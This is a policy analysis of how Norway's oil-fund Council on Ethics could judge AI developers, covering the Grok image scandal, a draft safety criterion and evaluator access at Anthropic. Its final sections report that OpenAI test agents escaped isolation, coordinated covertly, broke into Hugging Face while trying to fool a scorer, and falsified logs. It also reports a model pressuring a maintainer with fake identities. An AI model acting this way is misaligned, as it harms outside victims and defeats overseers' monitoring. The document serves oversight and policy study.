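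The Council concluded that there was an unacceptable risk that Cognyte was contributing to serious human rights abuses.

Several of these steps follow the Mestad committee's advice on surveillance technology. The committee pointed out that governments may have good reasons to watch people, and that the real violation is often how they use the information, such as to detain, torture or kill someone. To decide whether the supplier contributed, it suggested asking whether the company knew or should have known the purpose, whether it sold a standard or tailored product, and whether it was also responsible for running and maintaining the system.

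The Council never showed that a particular government had used Cognyte's software to find a particular person and then tortured them. It also had fewer sources than the list of countries suggests, since the allegations about Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Bahrain and Peru all came from the same *Haaretz* article. Even if each of the five steps was 90 percent certain and independent of the others, the whole chain would be only about 59 percent certain. That is far too low for a criminal conviction and just about enough for a civil claim, but it seems like more than enough for an investor deciding whether to own a company that may be helping torturers.

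Norges Bank followed the advice and excluded Cognyte on 15 December 2022, as SWFI's *Cognyte Software Added to Norway SWF Ban List* (2022) reported. A month later, Reuters' *Israel's Cognyte won tender to sell intercept spyware to Myanmar before coup* described documents about a deal that the Council had not mentioned. The deal predated the recommendation, so it does not confirm the Council's prediction, but it fits the pattern. By then, more than 60 Israelis had asked their attorney general to act against Cognyte for alleged complicity in crimes against humanity in Myanmar. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cognyte Software lawsuit* (2023) lists that case as ongoing.

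Companies that cooperate can fare better. Two other companies partnered with a state-owned telecommunications company in Myanmar whose network the government could use to spy on people. Norges Bank placed them under observation in 2023. They met the Council several times, separated their organisation and finances from the state-owned company and began regular human rights checks. In December 2025, the Council reported that the companies were working more systematically to reduce the risk.

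### Policies and practice

Cognyte sent the Council its internal guidelines, which contained nothing about the risks in question. Even a good policy would not have settled the matter, because the Council has found over the years that companies often have strategies for preventing violations but don't necessarily carry them out. Companies involved in financial crime, for example, tend to respond with codes of conduct, training and whistleblowing systems, but differ widely in how far they follow them.

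The Council therefore asks for things that are harder to produce for show: risk assessments, whistleblower reports, action plans and evidence that the company has put its measures into effect. It also looks for solid support from senior managers and for lower-level staff who regard the rules as their own. Rules that outside consultants wrote and maintain are a bad sign.

Where it can, the Council has investigators inspect companies in person. In 2025 it began inspections of shoe factories, which it aims to extend to every shoe manufacturer the fund invests in in certain countries with a high risk of labour abuses. The investigators also interview employees. At the few manufacturers they had examined by the end of 2025, they found no violations serious enough to justify exclusion.

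That result is useful because press reports and campaigners can raise suspicion about a company but rarely clear it, since factories without serious problems are seldom reported on. The shoe inspections gave the Council direct evidence of what the companies did, while in the Cognyte case it had to infer the company's role from other people's reports and from what the company left out of its replies.

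The Council can also learn a lot from interviews and documents. In India it investigated companies where 90 percent of the workers had migrated from other parts of the country. Almost none had a formal contract. They worked long hours and could not join a union, and the investigators found serious harassment of women. The Council has found that such investigations give it something concrete to discuss with a company, and some companies have improved conditions as a result.

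The Council notes that it can't always send investigators to the places where conditions are worst. It can't send them to the Gulf states because they would be in danger. When it examined companies that run delivery services there in 2025, it used information from reliable media and credible campaign groups, which is weaker evidence. The question was also harder, because the couriers work for staffing agencies but wear the delivery companies' uniforms. The Council had to establish the companies' connection to the abuses as well as the abuses themselves.

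### When the science is uncertain

In environmental cases the Council may know exactly what a company is doing and still not know how much damage it will cause. Companies that clear tropical rainforest for mines or plantations often promise to restore it later. Scientists are quite unsure whether such ecosystems can recover.

Here the Council relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage is not a good reason to delay action. If an area has high conservation value and the possible damage is large or long-lasting, the Council may find an unacceptable risk even if the company's plans look reasonable and the national authorities have approved them. It may also consider the damage other companies have already done in the area, because a forest under heavy pressure can tolerate less additional harm. This in effect shifts the burden of proof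 toward the company. The Council does not have to show that the forest will never recover, and the company may be excluded even if it promises to restore the forest.

Eramet's nickel mine in Indonesia threatened old forest with animals and plants that live nowhere else, as well as the uncontacted people who depend on that forest. If the Council had waited for proof that they could not recover, the proof would have come too late to help them.

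This part of the Council's work comes closest to what judging AI safety would require, since many of the harms people fear from AI have not happened yet. But nobody disputes that a mine removes trees, and the uncertainty is about whether the forest will grow back. With AI, experts also disagree about how the harm would come about.

Precaution also does not help much when the Council lacks basic facts about a company. In 2025 the Council looked into large producers and users of PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that build up in people and animals. The possible harm was serious, but the Council struggled to find out which substances each company made and how much, and it knew very little about producers in Asia. It could not tell whether some companies did more damage than others, so it dropped the investigation.

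## Which criteria would cover unsafe AI development?

None of the fund's ethical criteria mentions AI. Politicians wrote them mainly with weapons, factories and mines in mind, though some are broad enough to cover part of what AI companies do. The Council on Ethics has said little about AI. Its chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, wrote in the foreword to the Council's *Annual Report 2023* that digitalisation and AI "will become increasingly important". Two years later the Council reported that it had worked on human rights abuses linked to digital technology. A developer could not tell from either remark what conduct would lead to exclusion. The best way to find out is to apply the criteria to particular harms.

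### Harm to identifiable people

The human rights criterion fits best when AI harms identifiable people. It covers serious or systematic violations. According to the Council on Ethics, the technology cases it has already considered under this criterion include surveillance systems, serious violence that followed online hate speech, and restrictions on freedom of expression.

Cognyte, the Israeli surveillance company, is the obvious precedent. If an AI company sold face recognition to a police force known for persecuting a minority, the Council could judge the company's contribution to the persecution in the same way, without taking a view on AI in general.

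The threshold is high, however. A hiring program that rejected women in dozens of countries might meet it, because the violation would be systematic, but a chatbot that gave one person terrible medical advice would not.

In *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral*, Tjøtta (2026) calls this way of working casuistry, or judging a new case by comparing it with a familiar one. It suits AI well as long as there is a similar familiar case.

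### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into the social network X, which xAI also owned. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women on X, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of 4.6 million images, so the figure for children is based on only about 100 images. The sample does not show how many of the 3 million were altered photographs of real people. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the number of sexualised images is very large.

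Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, which regulates online services in Britain, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop making and distributing the images.

xAI first limited image-making on X to paying customers. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reporters from Reuters then tested Grok and still got sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the people had not consented.

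The Council could not have taken up the case at the time, because xAI was a private company and the fund had no shares in it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The Council would therefore now have to assess SpaceX, and could do so only if the fund owned SpaceX's shares or bonds.

If it did, choosing a criterion would be easy. Sexual images made without consent violate the right to privacy, and the ban on sexual images of children is one of the least disputed rules in international law. The conventions that contain these rules bind states rather than companies, but the Council still uses them as a reference.

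xAI's contribution is also fairly clear, since it did a good deal more than hold the door open for a bank robber. Users typed the requests, but xAI's system made the images on xAI's computers and its social network published them. The company could hardly have been surprised either, since it had launched a "spicy" mode for sexual content months earlier.

The future risk is harder to assess. In January 2026 the case for an unacceptable risk was strong, because the images were still appearing and the first fixes had not worked. If later fixes did work, the case would weaken every month. The Council would want the company's test results and the regulators' conclusions, since an open investigation does not establish anything. If there were convincing evidence of improvement, observation would probably suit SpaceX better than exclusion, although the Council could not recommend either under the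 interim guidelines.

### Armies and their software

The product-based weapons rule lists its examples after the word "include", so one could argue that it also covers weapons that choose their own targets. But politicians would probably have to decide that, as they did for submarines that carry nuclear weapons. A general-purpose model that an officer uses to summarise reports is clearly neither a weapon nor a key component of one.

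The Council can use the rule on selling weapons to warring states only for types of weapon that may hit civilians in particular, and only if the deliveries are continuing or recent. It also needs authoritative reports that the buyer consistently breaks the rules of war. When the Council investigated arms used in Gaza, some of the deliveries fell outside the rule because of the type of equipment. Software that ranks possible targets would probably fall outside it for the same reason, even if it led to more civilian deaths than a shipment of rifles.

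Another rule covers all military equipment sold to a few heavily sanctioned states, which in 2023 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Syria. The Council does not have to show how the buyer uses the equipment or that the buyer is at war. An AI system built for the Russian army would probably count. But the developers in the fund's portfolio are mostly American, and sanctions already keep them from making such a sale.

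The criterion on violations of individuals' rights in war or conflict is the most useful of the four for military AI. The Council on Ethics describes the criterion's wording as open, and has applied it to settlement builders, oil companies and telecommunications firms. A developer that trained a targeting system for an army known to bomb civilians would be close to the violation, while a firm that rented ordinary cloud computing to the same army would be further from it.

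### Misuse by strangers

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into hospital networks, and patients die. The developer did not know the gang and had probably forbidden such use. Is the developer contributing to a violation?

The existing criteria fit unsafe AI development badly. The ban on biological weapons does not cover a chatbot that could help someone make one, because the chatbot's developer neither develops nor produces the weapon. If the gang demanded a ransom, the Council could try the criterion on serious financial crime, but it has used that criterion mainly for bribery and money laundering. The human rights criterion fits better, since people lose their lives, but the Council would still have to connect the developer to a crime committed by a stranger.

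A company can be connected to the misuse of its model, since a looser link is enough when the violation is especially grave and foreseeable. If a company's tests show that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company releases it without working filters, it has a written record of the danger, which a shopkeeper selling a hammer to a stranger normally does not have.

This argument would be much weaker against a developer that had taken reasonable precautions that were then circumvented. Perversely, it would also fail against a developer that had never run the tests, unless the Council treated the failure to test as negligence, which it could.

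### Loss of control and the clause for everything else

If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did serious damage, the company would be directly responsible, because no customer or criminal would have misused the system. The Council would not need to show that the company had contributed to someone else's misconduct. But it would struggle to identify a norm the company had violated before the damage occurred, because no convention requires a company to stay in control of its software.

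The last conduct-based criterion covers "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". It is meant for cases that no other criterion covers. The Council has used it against companies prospecting for oil off Western Sahara on behalf of Morocco, which has no sovereignty over the territory's resources. It has also applied it to Elbit Systems, an Israeli company that supplied surveillance equipment for the separation barrier in the West Bank. More recently, the Council has considered companies that directly help Russia's war effort, and farms that treat large numbers of animals cruelly.

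That is a very mixed collection, and nothing in the wording excludes AI. But the Council has relied on more than its own sense of right and wrong. In the Elbit case it relied on an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. It took up animal welfare systematically after a government-appointed committee recommended this and the Storting agreed in 2021. The committee had pointed to Norwegian law, an EU treaty and international standards. The Council then decided not to act against any treatment of animals that is legal in Norway.

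The Storting could likewise state in a debate that grossly reckless AI development falls under the existing clause, without amending the clause. The Council could probably act without such a statement, but its authority would be weak because it would be telling some of the world's largest companies that they had violated a fundamental norm that no parliament had yet recognised.

On 13 November 2026 the Norwegian government appointed an expert group to assess quickly what AI means for the country's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Jørgenrud (2026) reports in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that it takes even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that gets completely out of control. This makes it harder to dismiss loss of control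 as science fiction. But the Council would need to know what companies must do about these risks, and the government has only asked the group how AI could affect Norway.

### Can there be a violation before there is a harm?

A developer might release a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, yet cause no deaths or known misuse. The criteria concern violations, but this case would have no identifiable victim or damage.

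Defenders of the existing rules can reply that the threshold already covers future harm, since the Council has acted before a loss occurred. It recommended excluding the builder of a hydropower plant in Sumatra because the project threatened the survival of the Tapanuli orangutan. An Indonesian cement company was placed under observation because its quarrying might damage 40,000-year-old cave paintings.

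This reply is good but incomplete, because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is as well as how it would happen.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends heavily on its probability. Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which most people would call unacceptable even though the pandemic probably won't happen. If the chance is really 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one death, lower than that of many ordinary factories. With the evidence it could gather today, the Council could not reliably determine which probability is closer to the truth.

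The Council might not have to choose. The Toronto-Dominion Bank case depended on the rules for preventing and detecting money laundering. A bank with poor controls breaks those rules even if no drug dealer uses it, so the Council can check for a violation without estimating how much drug money will flow through the bank.

The same approach would work for AI. The Council would ask whether a company had tested its models properly, secured their weights and kept its agents under control. These questions are hard, but they concern the company's conduct rather than the probability of a catastrophe. Answering them requires some agreement on what proper safeguards are. Banks are subject to detailed laws on money laundering, but AI developers have had rules of this kind only since 2025.

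### What the new AI laws require

The table shows the main norms that a criterion on AI safety could draw on, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Norm | Legal status | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
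| Safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | A written safety framework, and risk assessments that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026; fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents; whistleblowers have protection |
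| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Not binding on companies | Companies should find, prevent and address harm to human rights |
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | Not binding on companies, though anyone affected can complain to a national contact point | The same approach, extended to the environment, corruption, technology and other matters |

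The Council on Ethics has used new norms in this way before. In 2022, governments agreed on the Kunming-Montreal framework, which sets goals for halting the loss of nature by 2030. The framework does not bind companies directly, but the Council says it has raised the level of care expected of them in areas with globally important wildlife. The Council could likewise treat the AI laws as evidence of what a careful developer does, including when it assesses companies the laws do not cover.

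However, the laws mostly require developers to assess risks, write down a policy and follow it, and do not specify how safe a model has to be. Under the EU code, each company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, but does not require those promises to be adequate. A reckless developer could therefore obey the law by promising little, while a careful one could break it by filing an incident report a day late. A breach is useful evidence for the Council, but neither a breach nor compliance should settle a case.

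xAI illustrates the gap rather well. It signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The four risks that the safety chapter singles out do not include sexual images of real people, so a developer could have handled all four perfectly and still caused the Grok scandal.

### Should the criteria come from the UN and the OECD?

The UN and OECD standards are older and much more widely accepted than the AI laws. Norwegians disagree about whether the fund's criteria should come directly from those standards.

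Grova (2026), in *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"*, thinks the criteria should follow international standards and sees no need for separate Norwegian ones. Norway's trade union confederation commissioned his report, and he used to work for the secretariat of the UN mandate that promotes the Guiding Principles, so his conclusion is not very surprising. His arguments are still worth taking seriously. Companies and governments across the world already recognise the standards, and a decision based on them is easier to defend against political pressure than one based on Norwegian rules. Under the standards, investors should also address the most severe harm first, whatever the size of the company or of their stake in it.

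The 2021 revision of the guidelines adopted the opposite view, that neither the criteria nor the threshold for exclusion should follow directly from the UN or OECD standards. This makes sense because those standards describe how a company or investor should handle every serious harm it is linked to, while the fund's criteria are meant only to pick out the few companies it should not own. Almost any large company is linked to some serious harm, so if such a link were enough for exclusion, the fund would have to sell a large part of its portfolio.

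Grova wants investors to try to influence a company first, and to consider selling if that fails and the harm is severe enough. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that exclusion needs a threshold. The standards do not set a precise one, so even if the 2027 framework builds on them, someone in Norway will still have to decide how severe the harm must be.

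For AI safety, the most valuable part of the standards is due diligence, the duty to look for possible harm and prevent it. A company that never checked whether its model could help terrorists would fall short even if no terrorist ever used it. The Council on Ethics has found that the UN principles gave companies and investors a common language for discussing such matters. But the principles were written for human rights in general, and they do not specify how long to test a model or how to guard its weights. A good criterion would probably combine the duty of care from the UN and OECD standards with the details from the AI laws and codes, but keep its own threshold.

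### A draft criterion

A conduct-based criterion along these lines could read:

> Norges Bank may exclude a company or place it under observation if there is an unacceptable risk that the company develops, uses or releases advanced AI systems with grossly inadequate safeguards against mass casualties or similarly grave harm, or contributes to others doing so. The Council shall assess how the company tests, secures and controls such systems in practice, taking into account recognised standards and comparable developers' safeguards.

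Under the draft, the violation is the lack of safeguards, as it was in the money laundering case. Individual abuses such as the Grok images stay under the human rights criterion, which already covers them.

The criterion's wording is vague. "Grossly inadequate" and "comparably grave" leave a lot to the Council's judgment, but so does "severe environmental damage", and the Council has built a consistent practice around that term. Borrowing a threshold from SB 53 would help. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than 1 billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. "Advanced" is harder to define. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A fixed limit would soon miss dangerous models, so the guidelines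 should let the Council update it.

A more serious problem is that the words "contributes to others doing so" could cover too many companies. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier developer. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to some of them and own large stakes in them. If any link were grounds for exclusion, one careless developer could lead the fund to exclude half of its largest holdings.

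Nvidia resembles the turbine supplier in the hydropower example from the previous committee's report, because its product is important but standard. An investor that pays for a particular model and gets early access to it is more like the bank that finances the dam, so the Council would hold that investor to a higher standard than Nvidia.

Comparing developers also creates a problem, because the least careless one looks good even if all of them have poor safeguards. A company could then lower its standards without risking exclusion, as long as its rivals did the same. But if the Council used only a fixed standard, it might have to recommend excluding the whole industry, which the Mestad committee ruled out. The draft therefore includes both a fixed standard and a comparison, and neither decides the matter alone. The Council would have to explain in each case how it had weighed them.

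Companies would also try to get round the criterion. The draft covers the use of AI inside a company because otherwise a developer could keep its most dangerous model unreleased and use it for its own research. It covers contribution because a listed company could leave the risky work to a private partner. It would be harder to deal with companies that comply only on paper. When the Council investigated shipbreaking yards in Alang, India, many could produce certificates of compliance with an international convention, but most lacked proper drains for the liquid waste that the convention is meant to control. An AI developer can just as easily hire someone to certify its safety framework. The draft therefore refers to what the company does in practice, but this wording will achieve little unless the Council can find out what that is.

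### Why not simply ban the product?

Some people think that building ever more powerful AI is wrong, no matter how carefully a company does it. They might prefer a product-based rule, under which the fund "shall" not own any company that makes frontier AI. The Council would then not have to assess companies' safeguards.

A ban on companies that develop frontier AI would be very hard for an index fund to carry out. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all train general-purpose models, and together they made up about 6 percent of the fund in mid-2026. No earlier product-based rule has excluded anything near that share. The frontier also moves every few months, so companies would enter or leave the ban as they caught up or fell behind, whereas tobacco companies are easy to recognise and go on making tobacco. The Council could set a threshold for the share of income that comes from AI, as the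 coal criterion does for coal, but Alphabet earns its money from advertising and cloud services that use AI throughout. Depending on what counted as AI income, a 30 percent threshold might catch a small AI company and miss Alphabet, or catch both and a few hundred software firms as well.

The ban would also treat the most careful developer the same as the most reckless one. Since neither could return to the fund by becoming safer, the ban would give them no incentive to improve their safety.

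Defenders of a ban can answer some of these objections. The fund already refuses to own Boeing, Airbus and Lockheed Martin, all large companies, because of their involvement in nuclear weapons. A formal ban also would not use up the managers' room to deviate from the index. Defenders could borrow Grova's argument that no company is too large for an index investor to hold accountable, although he favours judging companies by their conduct. They could also narrow the ban to companies openly trying to build AI that surpasses humans at everything. The point about incentives would not persuade them, because makers of cluster munitions are excluded however good their safety procedures are.

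They would, however, need broad political agreement that the product itself is unacceptable. Norway could exclude nuclear weapons makers from the portfolio because its politicians had such an agreement, and even that is now weakening. NHH notes that the Gjedrem committee's proposal on allied nuclear weapons could let several American and European defence companies back in. There is no comparable agreement about frontier AI, and the Norwegian state earns a good deal of money from the companies that make it.

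## What can an outsider find out about an AI developer's safety?

The draft criterion depends on what a developer does in practice, but the Council has no legal power to enter a company's offices, demand documents or question employees under oath. It can only collect what developers publish and what regulators, researchers, employees and courts reveal about them.

| Source | Who controls it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
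|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The developer | What the company has promised | The promises may be weak, and the company can rewrite them |
| Model reports | The developer | How a particular model did in tests, and its known faults | The company picks the tests and may leave out models that only its staff use |
| Disclosures required by law | The developer, within limits set by the law | Serious incidents and broken promises | Much of the information goes only to regulators |
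| Stock-exchange filings | The company's managers and lawyers | Risks that could cost shareholders money | A long list of possible dangers hides the likely ones |
| Government institutes' tests | The institute, but usually with access the developer grants | Dangerous abilities, including ones that require secret knowledge to test | The findings may stay secret |
| Independent evaluators | The evaluator draws the conclusions; the developer controls access | Whether private data support the company's claims | The evaluator needs the developer's goodwill |
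| Comparative ratings | The organisation that awards the grades | Which companies promise or disclose less than their rivals | Good paperwork can earn a good grade |
| Whistleblowers | An individual employee | What the company wanted to hide | One person sees only part of the company and may hold a grudge |
| Court papers | The parties and the judge | Internal documents and admissions | A complaint gives one side's allegations, and a settlement may leave them untested |

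### What developers write about themselves

Safety frameworks are easy to find. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, keeps a list that by February 2025 included frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Council could quickly compare what these companies promise, but it would learn little about whether they keep their promises.

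Model reports, often called system cards, show more of what a developer actually does. A developer normally publishes one when it releases a model, but its own staff may have been using the model for months by then.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed several of these in 2026. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether one model might sabotage the company's work, and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. However, METR (2026) did not think a February report on the risks of automating AI research adequately supported its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. An investor with only the published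 reports would have struggled to tell which one to trust.

Stock-exchange filings have one advantage over these documents: investors can sue a listed company for misleading them. Filings can therefore contain admissions that a company does not make elsewhere, as Cognyte's annual report did about Meta's findings. However, filings cover risks to the company's shareholders. If a developer's model might harm a million people at little cost to the company, the filing could mention it in one sentence or leave it out.

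### METR inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company that builds new models faster has less time to test each one, and outsiders have less time to notice a problem.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic's offices on the study, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". But METR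 did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, and Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

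The index was only part of METR's case. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts. METR could publish a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

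Halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. For an ethics council, this might have been the study's most useful number, because it is hard to fake and is good evidence of a company's priorities.

METR's independence is also open to question. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Anthropic has since brought METR closer by giving six of its employees workspace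 and access to internal tools in October, though it kept the right to require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Gyges is right about authority, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have been quite critical, which is some evidence that METR says what it thinks.

### What is left for an investor

An investor sees less than METR did, and the missing information can change the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's best estimate in that version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

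METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own early warning thresholds. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. An outsider may therefore be unable to check whether a developer has kept to its own framework, let alone whether the framework is good enough.

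The Council could rely on METR's judgement, but Anthropic decided what METR could see and what METR could then show to others. When the Council relied on Meta's findings about Cognyte's fake accounts, Meta had not needed Cognyte's permission to look at its own platforms. Courts accept expert witnesses who know more than the judge, but the other side can usually examine the material behind an expert's opinion.

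A council should not count the redactions heavily against Anthropic. Cognyte's silence was a warning sign, but Anthropic gave outsiders access for eleven weeks, and a developer that never does so has no redactions to count. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on risk assessments, but not Microsoft or xAI. A council that counted published faults would penalise the most open companies, so it should compare how much access each company gives before it compares what the evaluators found.

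### Tests, ratings, leaks and lawsuits

Government institutes can bring in expertise that private evaluators lack, for example on biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best known, depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. In one of its tests, a model called Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Anthropic disclosed this, according to Bot Mutiny, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The episode is worrying, but an investor cannot tell from it whether the model is worse than those of developers that have disclosed nothing.

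The new AI laws produce more information, but investors will never see much of it. In California, developers report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the public has no right to read the reports. Under the EU's code of practice, developers send their full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The laws also let companies black out trade secrets in some of what they publish. The Council could ask a company for its reports to regulators, but the company could refuse.

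Outsiders can use ratings to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which experts grade developers. The experts use public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

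The index could help the Council choose which companies to look at first. It is much less useful as proof, because its experts depend on the same public documents as everyone else. OpenAI shared the index's top grade about seven months before its agents broke into another company.

Whistleblowers can reveal information that the Council couldn't get from a questionnaire. But until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. California's law now protects some employees who report such risks, but the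 Council still can't rely on someone coming forward when it plans an investigation.

Court papers differ from other sources because a public authority can force a company to answer. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how much this power adds to what outsiders can learn.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI relaxed some of its usual safeguards to test how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running these models were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to reach one another and the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

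OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and others going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing. The repair happened to wipe the message board, but the people in charge of the repair did not understand what the board meant. By 8 July the agents had built a new one.

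The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

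OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It promised stricter isolation, closer monitoring and tougher alignment requirements, meaning checks that a model does what its developers intend.

On 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a court to order changes at the company and take away any profits from practices he considers illegal. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

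### Who could confirm what

The evidence is strongest on the victim's side. Hugging Face had its own records and published a detailed account in July, before OpenAI published its full report, so outsiders don't have to rely on OpenAI to know that the break-in happened. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. An employee who helped write the account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

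The account of what the agents did among themselves relies on material that OpenAI supplied. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

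OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. Like Anthropic, OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reported that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text describes. This is considerably better than a company emailing a few documents of its choice.

METR also concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected a common explanation, shared by Hugging Face, that the agents were trying to get the answers. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the records it examined.

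But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The warnings in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the planned fixes were out of scope. METR did not check OpenAI's own report either. The investigators admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their choices about how to write their report, but they stood by its conclusions.

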